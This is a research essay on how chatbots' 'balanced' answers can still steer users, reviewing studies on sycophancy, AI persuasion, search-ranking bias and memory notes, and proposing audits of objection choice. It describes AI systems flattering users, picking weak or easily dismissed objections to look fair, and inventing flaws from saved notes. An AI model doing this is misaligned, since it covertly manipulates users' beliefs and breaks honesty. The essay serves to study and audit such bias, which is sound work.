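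Looking unbiased differs slightly from looking honest. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in 2020 that people can see a source as honest but biased, as they might a proud grandparent, and that perceived bias lowers a source's credibility even when the source seems honest. Few users suspect a chatbot of lying about the total view, but they may well wonder whether it favors that view, and including an objection seems to ease that worry.

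Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, found in three studies with 963 people that those with strong attitudes reported being more open to a contrary position when the message acknowledged both sides. However, the message did not reliably change their attitudes.

### Whether people see AI as neutral

A chatbot may look impartial even before it mentions any objection. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term *machine heuristic* for the rule of thumb that machines are objective and have no agenda. In a 2019 experiment, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim found that people who held this belief strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human agent. This shows the belief can affect behaviour, though trusting a machine with a card number is different from trusting its account of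 a moral debate.

Users may also call an AI fair because it agrees with them. The Transmitter describes a March 2026 study in *Science* that tested 11 models and found they affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering responses more and often described the models that gave them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

On politics, however, Americans do notice a slant when researchers ask them to look for one. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, presented in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford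 GSB, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Unlike ordinary users, these participants knew they were judging slant and saw answers from different models side by side. The same person reading a single answer at home could miss a slant they would have recognised in the study. The research also concerned American politics, where most people know roughly what each party would say, whereas newcomers to population ethics have no such knowledge to compare an answer with.

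Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers then expressed more ambivalence, users perceived them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This supports the first step in the mechanism, because the more ambivalent answers earned more goodwill. But the study measured how slanted the answers looked to users, so it can't show whether the ambivalent ones changed fewer minds. A builder who uses fairness ratings to judge a safeguard meant to keep answers balanced could end up choosing whichever objection makes the answer look fairest.

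### Whether readers relax their scrutiny

In 1995, Joseph Priester and Richard Petty tested whether people scrutinize arguments less when the source seems honest. They gave some people strong arguments and others weak ones, because the more carefully people read, the more the strength of the arguments should affect how convinced they are. Among people who don't usually enjoy thinking hard, the strength of the arguments mattered more when the source's honesty was in doubt. These people had apparently decided that an honest source needed less checking. People who enjoy thinking hard examined the arguments in either case.

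Relaxed scrutiny therefore helps an answer with poor arguments most, since a careful reader would have accepted good ones anyway. It should also affect some users much more than others. However, the participants in these experiments weren't reading AI answers, and the source seemed honest to them because of what they had learned about it, not because it had raised an objection.

### Whether the remaining lean becomes more persuasive

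Even if the first two steps are real, they could have little effect on belief, because an objection also gives the reader a reason to doubt the claim. The earlier meta-analyses showed that two-sided messages persuade about as well as one-sided ones on average.

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) shows how hard it can be to turn trust into persuasion. Its three experiments involved 1,124 people recruited in Germany who initially believed in homeopathy. In the two-sided versions, participants read that some individual studies support homeopathy but that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. Some read about the supportive studies first, and others the scientific consensus. In the first two experiments, these participants rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy after each part.

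Starting with the supportive studies raised trust. After the first part, people who had read about those studies rated the research 5.35 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 5.63 in the second. People who had read the consensus rated it 4.81 in both. At the end, the people who had started with the supportive studies were also more likely to say that homeopathy doesn't work, by about 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

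The third experiment repeated this result, with a difference of 18 points, but left out the trust ratings for some participants. Among those participants, the order made no reliable difference. People who had just called the research trustworthy probably found it awkward to reject its overall conclusion. A chatbot could create the same awkwardness by presenting the user's side and asking "Does that seem fair so far?" before giving its own view.

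In the same experiment, some participants read only the consensus. Three of the four two-sided versions changed fewer minds than this one-sided message, and the fourth did not reliably differ from it. So acknowledging the other side did not make the message more persuasive, even for an audience that might be expected to welcome it. But the acknowledgement contained real evidence for homeopathy, and a chatbot that picked a trivial objection would give the reader much less reason to doubt its claim.

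Tone may also matter. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a plain tone, without hedges or phrases such as "undoubtedly", were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. A plain tone can therefore be more persuasive than an emphatic one, though this doesn't mean that adding hedges makes an answer more persuasive.

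Each AI response supported one side, but participants sometimes misread which one. In 19.3% of cases, they moved away from the AI's actual position, while in 12.2% they moved away from the position they thought it held. The lean of a two-sided answer is presumably even easier to miss.

### One opposing result near the top

The best-known evidence that a little balance can hide a large bias comes from Epstein and Robertson's experiments with search engine rankings, published in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) and reprinted in Epstein's (2023) testimony to the US Senate. The first four experiments used an Australian election because American participants were unlikely to have opinions about it.

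Participants read short biographies of the two candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real results, six to a page. A third of participants saw pages that favoured Gillard first, a third saw pages that favoured Abbott first, and the rest saw a ranking that favoured neither. Afterwards, they said again how they would vote and could write down anything about the search results that had bothered them. Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware of the bias if they mentioned it in these comments.

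In the first experiment, every result on the first page favoured the same candidate. The researchers then hid the bias by moving one result that favoured the opponent into fourth place, and in another experiment into third place. The last column below is calculated from the published vote counts.

| First page of results | Participants | Noticed the bias | Increase in the favoured candidate's supporters | Net gain as a share of all voters who saw biased rankings |
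|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six favour one candidate | 102 | 25% | 48.4% | 22 points |
| Opponent in fourth place | 102 | 15% | 63.3% | 28 points |
| Opponent in third place | 102 | 0% | 36.7% | 16 points |
| Opponent in third place, online repeat | 2,100 | 8.6% | 37.1% | 19 points |

When the opposing result was in third place, none of the voters mentioned the bias, but they still moved towards the favoured candidate. That experiment was small, and the final votes of its three groups did not differ reliably. The online repeat is much stronger evidence, because it had about 20 times as many participants and found almost the same shift.

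Epstein and Robertson's results in the table suggest that one prominent opposing result doesn't cancel the effect of the others. They don't show that the opposing result made the rankings more persuasive. The shift was larger with that result in fourth place and smaller with it in third, and the margins of error for all three small experiments overlap. Epstein and Robertson also didn't ask whether the search engine seemed fair.

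This item may not even have been what hid the bias. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment online with a British election and undisguised biased rankings. Only 8.1% of participants who received no warning mentioned the bias, about the same as in the disguised online version, and the number of supporters rose by 39.0%. By contrast, 38.2% of participants in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) noticed the bias in undisguised results about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Awareness evidently depends on more than whether one opposing result appears near the top.

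Noticing the bias didn't protect people either. In the large online experiment from 2015, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among those who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who didn't. In the British version, the figures were 67.9% and 36.8%. Epstein and Robertson suggest that some people trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. But the researchers didn't choose who noticed the bias, so the people who noticed may have differed from the others in other ways.

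The size of the effect is also disputed. Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that readers can easily mistake the headline measure, the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, for the share of voters who changed sides. In the first experiment, for example, the number of supporters rose by 48%, from 31 to 46, but that was only 15 more among 68 people. In a later experiment with 2,150 voters during India's 2014 election, the increase was 10.6%, and Zweig calculates that the net gain for each candidate was only 2% to 4% of voters. The widely quoted figure of "20% or more" is based on a version of the Indian result that leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate.

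Even allowing for Zweig's criticism, some of the effect remains. The Indian participants knew the candidates well, so their results are a better guide to real elections, while the Americans, who chose between unfamiliar politicians, are more like newcomers to an academic debate. Epstein and Li found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on three topics unrelated to elections, among people who said they had no strong beliefs about those topics. But the same researcher led the original study and all these follow-ups, so they are weaker confirmation than results from an unconnected team.

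The British experiment also tested warnings. A banner naming the candidate the rankings favoured reduced the increase in supporters from 39.0% to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate that result favoured reduced the increase to 13.8%. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, which fits the idea that suspicion makes readers search more carefully. The banner alone did not reliably change how people browsed, so it must also have reduced the bias in some other way. Only rankings that alternated between the candidates prevented the effect altogether.

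Alternating between the two sides works when two candidates have equally good material, but it would create false balance on a question where one side has a much stronger case. The experiments also differ from an AI answer because participants could open all 30 results. If a chatbot gives five points for the total view and one against it, the user can't see the objections it left out.

### Why a warning helped in one study and failed in another

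A biased writing assistant can influence people who think it is balanced. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave people a writing assistant that argued either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays while an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools. People who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than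 people who wrote without help. This shift was larger than the one among people who only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", although the researchers had designed them to favour one side. An AI can evidently seem balanced without mentioning any objections.

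The second experiment covered the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions.

A September 2026 study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the opposite. Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read the general warning described earlier, that models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 0–100 scale.

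Telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable added effect. Readers may need that information to identify deliberate steering, but apparently not to resist it. The warnings also didn't reliably change people's general trust in AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100.

The two studies may disagree because people were doing different things. In a conversation, the argument remains the AI's and the user can question or reject it, while a writing suggestion becomes part of the user's essay. Williams-Ceci mentions that this could change people's minds by leading them to adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the arguments they wrote about more easily. A warning about the AI does little to interrupt any of these processes, because by then the words seem to be the user's own.

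The wording of the warnings could matter too. Orchinik and Rand told people explicitly that an AI can have motives and select what it presents. Dolan says the writing study's warning was explicitly about bias, but Science News Explores compares it to the familiar notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which gives readers less reason to suspect a slant. The writing experiment that tested warnings was also smaller, with 1,097 people split among several groups, so it could more easily have missed a moderate benefit. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could give people the same arguments and warning, and vary only whether the arguments arrive in a conversation or as writing suggestions.

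The conversation study is more relevant to someone reading a chatbot's answer about the total view, and the writing study to a student who asks the chatbot to help draft an essay on both sides. Neither study tested an answer designed to look balanced. A warning that an AI may emphasise one side could fail with such an answer, because a reader who sees an objection in it may decide that the warning doesn't apply.

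### When the credibility is deserved

People often have good reason to trust a source more because it mentions the other side. Honest people who know a subject usually know its difficulties, and a speaker who admits them gives listeners something to use against the speaker's argument. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) discusses presenting both sides as a way to correct false beliefs. A doctor who describes a vaccine's real side effects before explaining why the benefits outweigh them has earned some trust, and the patient is better off trusting the doctor.

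A statement should raise a reader's trust in its source only to the extent that a biased source would be less likely than a fair one to make it. Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be fair or to be biased towards the total view. If a fair chatbot would raise the Repugnant Conclusion 80% of the time and a biased one 20% of the time (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing the objection should raise the reader's belief that the chatbot is fair from 50% to 80%. But if both would mention the difficulty of measuring wellbeing 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. As in the earlier model of biased experts, a biased source has good reason to include a few harmless objections.

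A chatbot therefore deserves the extra credibility when the objection it raises actually weakens its case and its conclusion reflects that. If it raises the Repugnant Conclusion and then defends the total view as confidently as before, it should explain why. If it favours one side, it should also say which. The models that Pradhan and colleagues tested usually didn't disclose their own view when they criticised a user's position, and readers can't allow for a view they don't know about.

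Readers can be too suspicious as well. A warning that makes someone discount every AI answer by half also weakens the accurate ones, including corrections of dangerous medical myths. Orchinik and Rand tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that a warning may work differently when an AI is correcting a factual mistake. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of slanted answers than of fair ones, and a study would have to include both kinds to measure that.

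## Fitting objections to the individual user

A chatbot that knows something about its user can give each person a different objection. Suppose someone writes that they accept the total view because a happy life is good, so more happy lives must be better. They add that they don't trust gut feelings about huge numbers and that they care a lot about wildlife. The chatbot could use any of these remarks to fit its objection to this user.

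| What the chatbot fits | Objection it shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can easily dismiss | The Repugnant Conclusion, told with trillions of people | The user already distrusts such intuitions and keeps the view, perhaps more firmly |
| The user's values | More people would leave less room for wildlife | The user takes it seriously, but the total view can count animals' wellbeing too |
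| The user's reasons | Someone who never exists misses nothing, so an extra happy life may not make the world better | The user has to defend the step on which their view depends |

All three answers look helpful because they respond to something the user said, but only the objection to the user's reasons tests the user's argument.

This kind of fitting is hard to catch because an objection that one person can easily dismiss may be serious for someone else. Two invented users, Ana and Ben, are both 60% confident in the total view. For Ana, the Repugnant Conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 9/10, and the point that the total view gives people a reason to have more children has a ratio of 1/2. For Ben, the ratios are 1/3 and 9/10. A chatbot that gives each of them the objection that will least reduce their confidence shows Ana the Repugnant Conclusion and Ben the point about children, and both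 end at 57%. With the objections swapped, Ana would end at 43% and Ben at 33%. A reviewer who read either of the original answers would see a well-known objection and no sign of a problem.

### Biased assimilation

People tend to judge evidence against their views more harshly than evidence for them, a habit psychologists call *biased assimilation*. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic demonstration in 1979. They chose 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a difference in quality between the methods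 couldn't explain the participants' judgments.

Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticized the other. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups said they held their original views more strongly. The materials included criticisms of each study and its authors' replies, so participants had ready-made reasons to dismiss whichever result they disliked. A chatbot that raises an objection and then answers it also gives the user a ready-made reason to dismiss that objection.

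Later research supports the finding of biased judgements better than the claim that the two camps moved apart. Lord and colleagues had asked participants how they thought their views had changed. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure in experiments published in 1993 and again found biased judgements, but they found no such divergence when they compared attitudes measured before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. People on both sides generally moved a little towards whatever evidence they had read.

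Some of the bias may also be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for believing that smoking causes cancer should suspect a mistake in a study that finds no link. This defence works only if the grounds really are good, and it doesn't justify becoming more confident after reading evenly balanced evidence.

An ordinary objection is therefore unlikely to make most people more extreme. But nobody in these experiments chose evidence because a particular participant would dismiss it, so the results are less reassuring about a system that picks objections for that reason.

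Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce the bias, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result reduced it greatly. A chatbot could similarly ask a user who dismisses an objection whether they would accept an equally strong argument for their own side.

### When the user's questions do the selecting

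People also choose much of the evidence they see and tend to prefer evidence that agrees with them, a tendency known as *selective exposure*. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether AI search makes this worse. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research a contested topic, such as cancelling student debt, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers scored each person's queries by subtracting the percentage that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it.

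The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot, and 16 with a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. Chatbot users wrote longer, more opinionated queries. Their attitudes hardly changed, but when they later read two new articles, one on each side, their agreement with the two differed by about twice as much as it did among search engine users.

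In a second experiment, which brought the number of chatbot users to 223, the researchers made some chatbots agree with the user and others disagree. The difference in queries was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 16 with a neutral one. With the disagreeing chatbot it was 12, which was not reliably lower than neutral. Users noticed the disagreeing chatbot's bias but did not reliably rate the agreeing one as more biased than the neutral one. Developers who rely on complaints to find bias may therefore miss bias toward the user's own view, which narrowed people's questions most.

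The chatbots in these experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the samples were small. In newer work, AI answers still often strengthen what people already think. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the most common outcome (28.7% of cases) was that the AI agreed with participants and they then held their position more strongly. In 21.0% of cases, the AI disagreed with participants and they switched to its position.

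Discussing a question with an AI doesn't necessarily bring opposing sides closer either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 AI conversations about 65 policy questions with earlier deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), however, suggests that talking with a chatbot that disagrees can help people reconsider their position before they discuss the issue with another person. People may have more reason to take an objection seriously when they are preparing for a discussion than when they read it at the end of an answer.

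### Saved notes and the language of the question

A user may get a fitted objection without saying anything relevant in the current conversation, because many AI systems save notes about their users. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect later judgements. In one set of conversations, a user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained about getting reassurance instead of correction. The model could save a note about this. The researchers then started a new session, with or without the note, and asked the model to assess an argument.

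Without notes, the five Claude models tested claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With notes from users who wanted tougher feedback, four of the five did so in 46% to 65% of cases. Opus 4.7 went from about 1% to 60%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, such as losing a pet, made some models less critical. Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 26% of the fallacies in a set of flawed arguments, up from 21%.

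With tough-feedback notes, the model invents a problem and may talk the user out of a good argument, which is a different harm from that of an easy objection. Neither user had asked for different standards of logic. Yet about 92% of the tough-feedback notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and most notes presented the request as a lasting preference. In other experiments by Liang and colleagues, models sometimes applied a request too broadly even when they had the original conversation instead of a note, so better note-taking alone may not solve the problem. A builder could let saved notes affect an answer's tone but keep them out of the step that chooses and assesses objections.

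Liang and colleagues show that a note can change a model's standards, so notes probably also affect which objections a model raises. However, they did not ask models to choose an objection to a theory, and they used another Claude model to judge the replies.

The language of a prompt can have a similar effect without any saved information. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own cases for and against a position. The prompt's language had the largest effect on passages about democracy and gender and the smallest on those about renewable energy. No language produced passages that leaned the same way on every topic, so a builder can't correct for the effect with one fixed adjustment. Much of the pattern was shared across models, so switching models wouldn't remove it.

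Some of this difference could come from the translations. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral passages a little over half as far as changing the language did. The models also refused to argue against a position nearly three times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three of the 11 models accounted for most of that difference. In every language, the models hedged the case against a position more heavily than the case for it. Someone who asks for objections may therefore get a weaker case than someone who asks for support, whatever language they use.

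### How much personal information adds to persuasion

If arguments tailored to the user were far more persuasive than general ones, a safeguard that tailored its objections could strongly steer users. The best-known evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study in which Americans debated either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

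That figure compares a personalised AI with an ordinary human, so it combines two differences. GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.9% relative to humans, and adding the information raised them by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 = 1.812). Neither increase was statistically significant on its own. The original paper reported that the second one was, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected range for that increase runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise, so personalisation could have had no effect or a large one.

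In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with AI systems that were trying to persuade them on political issues. The researchers personalised some conversations in three ways, from telling the model the participant's opinion and reasons to training it on personal data. On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made a larger difference, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

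The conversations averaged seven turns, so a model with no advance information could still learn a participant's reasons and answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and some of that advantage may come from such replies. Their 0.43-point estimate covers only the effect of giving a model personal information in advance, or training it on that information, so it doesn't mean that responding to a person's reasons is useless.

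Evidence on matching arguments to people's values is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, published in 2024, reports that ChatGPT could influence people's attitudes and intentions with messages fitted to their personality, politics or moral values. But in the British study, the model was less persuasive when told to reframe its case in terms of the listener's moral values than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. It may have given less evidence because it used some of its words to discuss values.

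A chatbot can also present itself with an identity chosen to suit the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots presented as members of their own party or the other one. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, polarisation fell, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The drop may be welcome, but it doesn't show that they understood the issue any better.

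All these studies measured attempts to change people's minds. A badly fitted balance safeguard instead leaves a user's mind unchanged when a good objection would have changed it. This takes little skill, because the chatbot only has to pick an objection that the user has already rejected. The small gains from personalised persuasion are therefore weak evidence of how well this would work.

### Objections to the user's own reasons

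The strongest evidence that objections fitted to the individual can help comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Average belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

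In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to this paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had found that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, adds that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. The corrected record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

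Other tests had similar results. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended it to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that it can also reduce belief in theories that are still emerging. Members of the original team worked on several of these follow-ups, so Nyhan's reproductions are especially useful.

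*Just the Facts* removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument cut this to 3.8 points. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no reliable difference, and neither did telling people that the AI would try to change their minds. In the second experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that chatted about something else. A single message written for the participant produced about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

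That last result is encouraging for balance safeguards, because many of them consist of one added passage. But none of these experiments compared evidence fitted to each person with equally good evidence written for everyone who holds the same theory. So although the AI's facts clearly mattered, we don't know how much it helped to aim them at each person's reasons.

The same approach can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI arguing for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one arguing against it. Users' ratings of helpfulness are therefore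 a poor guide to whether an argument fitted to them is correcting their beliefs.

Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction protects people less in philosophy, because a fact check wouldn't catch an objection that is true but weak, such as the difficulty of measuring wellbeing. A chatbot can still choose an objection to fit the user's reasons, but it should present it as a challenge to one step of the argument and add any serious objection that applies regardless of those reasons.

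### Comparing answers across users

An answer written for one person is harder to inspect than a page of search results, as *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out. A builder can get around this by inventing the users. The procedure is to ask one question on behalf of many user profiles and compare the objections that come back:

1. Start with a version that contains no information about the user.
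2. Create profiles that differ from it in one respect only, such as a stated opinion, a stated reason, a moral or political outlook, a saved note, or the language of the question.
3. Ask the question in several dozen different wordings, using the same set for every profile and a fresh conversation each time.
4. Record which objection each answer gives most space to, and whether the answer rebuts it. Whoever does this should not know which profile produced the answer.
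5. Compare the counts between profiles.

A few prompt wordings aren't enough, since in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues even ten passages from differently worded prompts were too few to place one model reliably on one topic in one language. With about 40 answers per profile, a builder would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 50% in how often an objection appears. The invented results below show what to look for.

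| User profile (40 answers each) | Repugnant Conclusion | Measuring wellbeing | Objection to "more happy lives must be better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 31 | 3 | 6 |
| Opposes the total view | 33 | 2 | 5 |
| Supports the total view | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Supports it because "more happy lives must be better" | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| No stated opinion, but a saved note asks for gentle feedback | 15 | 19 | 6 |

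Supporters of the total view see the measurement objection in half of the answers they get, while opponents almost never see it. Nothing about supporting the view makes that objection more relevant, so the chatbot is probably protecting their opinion. The saved note has a similar effect, though it shouldn't affect the choice of objection. The user who gave a reason usually gets an objection to it, which is sensible, but most of these answers also drop the Repugnant Conclusion. The chatbot should show the fitted objection alongside the one it would show anyone else, or at least name the one it leaves out.

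Cheon's tests with sceptical users varied only how much doubt the user expressed, and a check that varied only that would miss the effect of the note. To test for differences between languages, the builder should use at least two independent translations of the question, so that one badly chosen word isn't mistaken for a bias.

When the chatbot has a good reason to fit an objection to the user, it can say so, for example by writing "You said that more happy lives must be better, so here is an objection to that step." The user can then see that the chatbot chose the objection for them and ask what other people would have been shown.

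## Auditing whether the objection shown is the strongest available

A user who sees one objection has nothing to compare it with. A builder or an outside reviewer can collect the alternatives and check how it ranks among them, in five steps:

1. Decide what "strongest" means.
2. Build a pool of objections to the same claim from published work, specialists and several AI models.
3. Have judges compare the objections in pairs, without knowing where any of them came from, and turn their choices into a ranking.
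4. Find the chatbot's objection in the ranking and calculate the *strength gap*, which is the difference in measured strength between the best objection in the pool and the one the user saw.
5. Repeat this for many questions and check whether the gap depends on which side the model favours.

Researchers have tested most of the tools this requires, though mainly on everyday debates rather than academic philosophy.

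### Choosing a meaning of "strongest"

Three reasonable definitions can pick three different objections to the total view.

| Meaning of "strongest" | Question for the judges | Possible winner |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging if sound | If this were correct, how much of the theory would be left? | Nobody can compare one person's wellbeing with another's, even in principle |
| Most convincing to experts | Which gives a specialist more reason to doubt the theory? | The Repugnant Conclusion |
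| Most belief-changing for readers | Which lowers readers' belief more? | Crowding |

If nobody could compare different people's wellbeing, there would be no total to calculate and the total view would be meaningless. But the claim that such comparisons are impossible is much stronger than the claim that wellbeing is hard to measure. If a specialist who is 60% confident in the total view gives this objection a 5% chance of being sound, taking it into account lowers their confidence only to 57%. An objection that has a 50% chance of being sound, and would halve their confidence if it were, lowers it to 45%. The crowding objection rests on a misunderstanding of the total view, but it could still move a newcomer who worries about overpopulation more than either of the other two.

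Persuasive arguments can also be wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer and asked again. The models abandoned the correct answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. People may react differently, but an audit that counted only changed minds would rate some of these false arguments as very strong.

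For most balance safeguards, the best standard is what convinces experts, because a user who can't check the arguments wants to know what a well-informed critic would say. The builder should choose the standard before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily pick whichever one makes the chatbot look good.

### Building the pool

Review articles and encyclopedia entries are a good starting point for academic questions. The builder should then ask specialists, including some who reject the claim, for the objections they take most seriously. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019), researchers asked ten meat eaters and ten vegetarians to counter each of six popular arguments for eating meat. Participants then voted for the counterarguments that communicated their message best. A vegetarian had written the winner in all six cases and the runner-up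 in five. The votes didn't measure the strength of the counterarguments, but they suggest that people who hold an objection state it better.

AI models can add to the pool but can't replace the people. In the study of newspaper debates by Kim and colleagues, a typical model told to vary its essays covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that human writers made. Five models together covered 73.9%, and 63.1% for longer essays in the *Boston Review*. Using several models is still worthwhile. Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question from all their models, and these arguments changed up to 23.6 percentage points more answers than arguments a model had written against itself.

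Specialists may also find more objections if they see a model's suggestions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries of long texts. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 27% of the time on their own and 45% with suggestions from a model.

Search software can find objections that someone has already written. *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge* (Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein, 2018) describes a method for finding the best reply to an argument from a debate website. The method looks for a text that discusses the same aspects of the topic but takes the opposite side. It ranked the best reply first 60% of the time when there were an average of 7.6 opposing candidates, compared with about 13% for a random guess. It succeeded about a third of the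 time when searching all 2,801 argument pairs in the test set. *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval* (Shi, Cao and Nguyen, 2023) reached 49% on the same collection with a newer language model, working mostly on the hardest version of the search.

In this research, the "best" counterargument is the one that most directly answers the original, which may not be the strongest. Shi and colleagues leave argument quality for future work. In their example, someone argues that a smoking ban would be hard to enforce, and the "best" reply is that about 99% of premises in Scotland complied with one. That answers the point about enforcement, but it may not be the strongest argument for a ban. If a chatbot defends the total view by saying that more happy lives must be better, a search for the most direct reply should find replies about happy lives and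 could easily miss the Repugnant Conclusion. This kind of search is useful for collecting candidate objections but not for ranking them by strength.

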